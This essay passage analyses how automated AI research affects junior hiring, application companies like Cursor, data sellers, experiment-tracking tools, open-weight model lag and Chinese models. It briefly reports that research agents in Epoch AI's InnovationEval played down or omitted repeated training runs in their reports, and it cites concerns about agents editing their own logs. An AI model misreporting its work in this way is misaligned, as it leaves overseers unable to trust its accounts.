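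Companies still have reasons to hire junior researchers. A junior researcher with good agents can do work that used to need several years' experience, and someone has to check the agents' output. Companies also need future senior researchers. Chan and colleagues warn that people who do less hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. A company that stopped hiring juniors could save money for a few years and then find that too few of its staff understood its systems.

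Frontier developers do not appear to publish their hiring or pay by seniority, so outsiders cannot tell which effect is larger. Even a clear fall in junior hiring could have causes other than automation. A company that owes $70.7 billion within a year might hire fewer people to pay for chips, even if its agents had replaced nobody. It might also slow its hiring after several years of very rapid growth. Automation would be the more likely cause if junior hiring fell first in the teams that used agents most, while those teams' budgets and output kept rising.

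Chan and colleagues consider headcount one of the easier measures for companies to track, and suggest that outsiders estimate it from public sources. They want it mainly as a measure of oversight rather than employment. If developers cut their research staff sharply, fewer people would be left to review what the agents do, and decisions about dangerous capabilities could rest with a handful of people.

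## Application companies, suppliers and open-weight developers

Automated research also affects the companies that build on frontier models, supply the developers or publish cheaper competing models. It improves the models and agents these companies use, but makes it easier for a supplier, a customer or a newcomer to do the work these companies do now.

### Companies that build on others' models

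An application company rents a model and adds software, connections to the customer's data, and support. It gets better models without paying to train them, but the model's developer can use the same model in its own product. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, supply models to coding tools such as Cursor and also sell competing agents, Codex and Claude Code.

Techzine reports that under this arrangement Cursor's annual recurring revenue rose from $100 million in early 2025 to more than $2 billion a year later. But the developers have a large cost advantage. If a customer pays an application company $100, of which $60 goes to a developer for tokens, the application company has $40 left for other costs. At Anthropic's ratio for the first half of 2026, about 15 cents of serving costs per dollar of revenue, those tokens cost the developer about $9 to produce. The developer could sell its own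 tool for $50 and have about $41 left for other costs.

One way out is to join a company that trains models. In April 2026 SpaceX, the owner of xAI, obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for their joint work, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026). SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August. The Decoder reports that Cursor gained access to SpaceX's large stock of chips, while xAI gained engineers after losing dozens of its own staff. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that Cursor was already offering Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI division.

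The purchase put Cursor's other suppliers in a difficult position. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new models before then (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*). It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, citing Elon Musk's admission under oath that xAI had broken them. OpenAI later extended the deadline, and on 2 December it agreed to keep its models in the tool, now renamed Grok Build, with stronger protections on how SpaceX can use their outputs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*).

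OpenAI did not give research automation as a reason, but the dispute shows how much an application company can depend on whether its supplier sees it as a competitor. If models become better at research, developers will probably have more reason to worry about who can use them and train on their answers. The December agreement suggests that contracts and technical safeguards can settle some of these conflicts.

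The best argument for application companies is that customers may want one tool that works with every model, especially while the best model keeps changing. 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026) reports that the command-line version of Grok Build still supports models from Anthropic and Google as well as open ones. Cursor contributed $608 million to SpaceX's revenue between the completion of the deal and the end of September. That is an annual rate of about $4.6 billion, compared with the $2.6 billion Techzine reported when the two companies agreed the deal. OpenAI's announcement did not visibly stop this growth, but the company's existing models were still available in Cursor throughout those weeks.

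Agents also make applications cheaper to build. According to 凤凰网, a small team used agents to rewrite part of Grok Build in weeks instead of the expected months. Competitors can use agents the same way to copy a successful product. *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) argues that checking software is becoming a bigger bottleneck than writing it. If so, a company that helps customers check agents' work might keep its business even as the underlying models improve.

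### Sellers of data and practice environments

Developers buy worked examples from experts, human ratings of models' answers, and practice environments. An environment is a simulated task, such as repairing a program or filing an expense claim, with software that grades the agent's attempt. Reinforcement learning needs many environments, so a developer with more research agents may at first buy more of them to train its agents.

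Later, agents could write the environments themselves. In the extreme case, if Mechanize achieved its goal of automating software engineering, the developers that buy its data could have their agents write the next batch. This is a forecast, and data sellers do not appear to publish figures showing whether agents are already reducing their sales.

Sellers may stay in business longer if reliable marking remains scarce. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 practice tasks and the marking software accepts a wrong answer in 2% of them. Someone then has to find the 2,000 tasks that reward the developer's model for wrong answers. Experts may also have to mark work that software can't, since models were worse than people at judging research proposals in *TASTE*.

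A data seller also learns what its customers are training their models to do, which makes its independence valuable. After Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, OpenAI, another customer, began winding down its work with the company. A seller that stays independent can still spread methods between competitors. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, found that American companies were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. A developer that wants to protect a research lead may therefore bring its data work in-house.

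### Experiment-tracking and evaluation tools

Experiment-tracking software records the settings and results of each training run so that researchers can compare them. More automated research means more runs to record, but whether the software's seller gains depends on how it charges. If ten researchers start using four agents each, a seller that charges $100 a month per person still earns $1,000 a month. One that charges per run could earn several times as much.

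The tests of research agents give companies a good reason to buy such records. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, agents played down repeated training runs or left them out of their reports, and a complete log would have exposed those runs. An agent could write a basic tracker cheaply, but a company might not want to rely on a log that the same agent can edit.

Large AI companies have already bought some of these sellers. CoreWeave, a cloud provider, bought Weights & Biases in 2025. That December, OpenAI agreed to buy Neptune, which then planned to close its service to other customers. These deals show that buyers value the tools, and that a developer that depends on an outside tool runs the risk that a competitor will buy it.

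Companies that evaluate models have a stronger reason to stay independent, because a developer's assessment of its own model is less credible than an outsider's. Laws that require outside audits would add to demand for independent evaluators. But that demand does not guarantee profits, because an evaluator that depends on a developer's money has a reason to please it. METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic.

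### Start-ups that sell automated research

Some start-ups sell research results rather than research tools. Automation helps them most directly, since a few people could take on projects that used to need a large team. Anthropic writes that agents increasingly let a company of 100 people match the output of a company of 1,000. It forecasts that such a company could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 people if AI progress keeps compounding.

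Anthropic sells the agents that would make this possible, and its forecast does not account for competition. Larger companies can use the same agents, so a small company gains ground only if it adopts them faster or uses them better.

These start-ups can most easily sell improvements that a customer can measure. If a start-up makes a customer's training code 1% cheaper to run and takes a fifth of the savings, it earns $200,000 a year from a customer that spends $100 million a year on training. A 1% saving on all of Anthropic's compute would be worth about $400 million a year at its third-quarter rate of spending, but Anthropic has its own engineers and agents and would be reluctant to show outsiders its training code. The most likely customers are companies such as Klarna, which train models but are not frontier developers. Google already sells AlphaEvolve to such companies.

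Start-ups may do better in fields that AI companies don't understand well. A company with a laboratory and rare data on battery chemistry, for example, could combine them with rented agents and sell the discoveries. Its advantage would come from the data and laboratory, which a better general model would not replace.

### How far behind open-weight models are

A frontier developer can charge high prices for a capability only until customers can get it more cheaply elsewhere. The lag between closed and open-weight models is a rough measure of how long that takes. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lag on 3 December 2026 by checking when closed models had reached the same scores as open-weight ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

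Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects earlier estimates, including some for particular skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) describes a separate estimate for cybersecurity by the UK's AI Security Institute.

| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability (ECI) | 4 months |
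| Semafor | August 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

The general figures for the lag may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. A developer can tune a model to a test it has seen, or train the model on another model's answers to similar questions, but these methods help less on a private test or in a customer's own work.

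The difference in capability can also be large even when the lag is short. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI when it came out on 20 April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. Its lead over Kimi of nearly 8 points equals more than six months of progress at 14 points a year.

Trend lines have been a poor guide to when the gap will close. In June 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extrapolated results on one benchmark to the date when the lag would reach zero. The forecast was half a joke, and the company warned against relying on a single benchmark. On the predicted date, Raschka estimated the lag at 93 days, using a different measure.

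### The House report on Chinese models

American companies are already using Chinese open-weight models. Two House committees published a report on 20 November, after an investigation that began in April and covered Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. The companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

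The committees found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best closed ones. They also found that no American open-weight model competes at the same price and performance. Raschka's figures are consistent with this, since Ergo was almost twice as far behind as Kimi. But the committees say that much of the use of Chinese models is hard to track, and three companies are too few to show how common it is.

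The committees attribute much of China's apparent progress to distillation. They say major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. They also describe a strategy of selling at a loss with state support, then tightening the terms. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

The report compares this with Huawei's network equipment. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if the developer stops publishing new ones, whereas OpenAI could have withdrawn its models from Cursor. The stronger argument is that the downloaded model would become outdated and can take months of work to replace. The report also warns that the models may behave in ways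 that ordinary evaluations miss, a risk that does not depend on what the developer does later.

The two Republican committee chairmen write that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in cybersecurity. They cite a Zhipu model that could build complete cyberattacks about as well as an Anthropic model from five months earlier. Epoch AI estimates the lead in this field at six to seven months. Either gap would leave little time to fix software before attackers had similar tools.

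### Whether cheap research helps followers catch up

Automation lowers the cost of research for open-weight developers too, and they no longer have to rent agents from their competitors. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow quickly. A company behind the leaders can run such a model on its own chips for research without needing a supplier's permission or paying its profit margin.

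Frontier developers have better agents and usually more chips for experiments. If leaders and followers both automate, the followers may repeat the leaders' progress a few months later. The record so far fits this better than it fits a rapidly narrowing or widening gap. The general lag was about three months in October 2025, four in spring 2026 and three again in December 2026. OpenAI's researchers greatly increased their use of AI during part of that period. But the lag estimates use different methods, and the largest increases in automation are too recent to have had much effect on released models.

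An open-weight developer that kept up technically might still make little profit, because any cloud company can download its model and sell access to it. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which hosts open models, processed more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March. The dates differ and tokens from open models usually cost less, so Fireworks does not necessarily earn more. But the comparison shows how much business can go to a host instead of a developer, and why developers might want licences that make large users pay.

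Some open-weight developers can accept low profits because a government supports them or because free models bring customers to their other products. Frontier developers have more to lose. Cloutier and colleagues describe a widespread fear that if open models stay close enough to frontier models, customers will treat them as interchangeable and choose the cheapest. Anthropic's rapid revenue growth suggests that this has not happened so far, but its customers can leave quickly.

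### Selling the best model or keeping it

A frontier developer can sell a new model and also use it in its own research. Withholding the model from customers mainly prevents competitors from using it or training on its answers, and also frees some chips for experiments.

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of what withholding a model would cost. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $16.8 billion and compute expenses of $9.9 billion. If keeping its next model internal for three months cost it 10% of its sales, it would lose about $1.7 billion in revenue and save perhaps $250 million on serving customers. The net loss would equal about 14% of its compute expenses, so withholding would make commercial sense only if it helped Anthropic's position more than spending that money on extra chips would. A company might accept the loss if it expected a permanent lead, but probably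 not if it expected competitors to reach the same level within three months.

*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecast in February 2026 that the automation of AI research would take place almost entirely behind closed doors. Most of the work does happen in private, but developers have kept selling models that can do much of it. Anthropic gave its staff access to Claude Mythos Preview before outsiders, then withheld the model from general release because of its hacking ability. It still used the model in Project Glasswing, which found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities in its first weeks. A developer can therefore share a model's benefits without selling access to everyone.

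A delay affects customers the same way whether the developer's motive is safety or competition. At the recent pace of progress, a three-month delay leaves them with a model about 3.5 ECI points weaker than they could have had, or about 7 points weaker if that pace doubles. An application company suffers more than most customers if the developer's own product gets the new model first. If only one developer delays, customers can switch to a competitor, which limits the damage as long as the leading companies' models are similarly capable.

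Open-weight developers limit how long closed developers can collectively hold back new models. If all closed developers stopped releasing models for six months, open models that started 93 days behind could overtake the closed models on sale, provided their progress did not depend on copying new closed models.

### Heavy and typical business users

Businesses with access to the same model can get different amounts of use from it. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) ranks the company's business customers each month by output tokens per active user. In January 2026, the top 10% produced 2.6 times as many tokens per user as typical customers (those between the 45th and 55th percentiles), and by June they produced 8.3 times as many.

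The ratio of heavy to typical use more than tripled between January and June, but heavy users' consumption may have risen by much more or less than that. It rose more than sixfold if typical use doubled, but only to 1.6 times its January level if new customers with little experience pulled typical use down by half. OpenAI also re-ranks customers each month, so the top group in June may contain different companies from the one in January.

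Some of the difference comes from how companies use AI. Each week, 21% of active users at the heaviest customers used plugins, which connect agents to company data and tools, compared with 9% at typical customers and 95% at OpenAI itself. Agents produce far more tokens than chatbots because they work through many steps, so a company that moves from chatbots to agents will rise in the ranking even if the agents achieve little.

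If the gap in token use reflects a gap in useful work, faster AI research could widen the differences between ordinary companies as well as between developers. Heavy users would benefit from a better model on the day it came out, while typical customers might take months to change how they work. Application companies could profit by making that change easier. OpenAI sells deeper use of its products as the way to close the gap, so evidence from customers' sales or costs would be more persuasive than token counts.

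### The case for broad automation

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett forecast that AI will earn most of its revenue, and create most of its economic value, by doing ordinary work such as administration, sales and customer service, rather than research.

American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Erdil and Barnett attribute about 0.2 percentage points of that to private research and development and another 0.2 to public research, together about a fifth of the growth. Investment in buildings, machines and other capital accounted for about half. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest.

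They then compare what would happen if AI added to different kinds of work. Economists use elasticities for this, which give the percentage rise in output for each 1% rise in an input:

new output / old output = (new input / old input)^elasticity

Erdil and Barnett put the elasticity of output at about 0.6 for labour and about 0.12 for research, so doubling all labour would raise output by about 52% and doubling research by about 9%. They acknowledge that other economists' assumptions imply an elasticity of about 0.3 for research spending. Doubling research would then raise output by 23%, still less than half the gain from doubling labour.

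They also doubt that AI will automate research before other jobs. They judged that only six of 14 tasks performed by medical scientists rely on abstract reasoning alone. The others involve work such as handling samples, using equipment and directing studies. They argue that an AI system that could do all 14 tasks could already do most other jobs.

This argument is weaker for AI research, which takes place almost entirely on computers. AI researchers are also expensive, and their employers know the work well and can automate it without asking a regulator. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports internal use consistent with this objection. Median use in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, compared with 13 times in its legal department. But use in ordinary work is also growing quickly. Among OpenAI's business customers, the number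 of weekly Codex users in legal jobs rose 108-fold between February and June, from a much smaller base than in engineering, where the number rose fivefold.

Erdil's company, Mechanize, aims to automate all work, according to the description of the podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. That gives him a financial interest in the broad-automation view, though the productivity figures come from official statistics and published research.

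### Who would earn the profits

Erdil and Barnett point out that the company that pays for research usually captures only part of its benefits. In AI, the open-weight lag limits how much a developer can capture. If a discovery earns a developer an extra $10 million a day until open models match it, the developer earns an extra $930 million with a lag of 93 days and about $2 billion with a lag of six and a half months. Once open models catch up, competition passes most of the benefit to customers through lower prices.

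If the broad-automation view is right and the lag stays short, the profits from ordinary work could go to companies with something scarcer than a good model. An application company might have customers who trust it with their data, and a cloud provider has chips that every model needs. But if agents also make applications easy to copy, the businesses that buy those applications could keep most of the gains. Erdil and Barnett advise AI developers to concentrate on agents for ordinary office work, because they expect these to be more profitable than brilliant research assistants.

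The best objection is that a developer could earn nearly all its revenue from models that do ordinary work and still owe its success to automated research, because AI research produces those models. Erdil and Barnett's historical figures cannot rule this out, because they come from a period when no research project could produce a worker that companies could copy.
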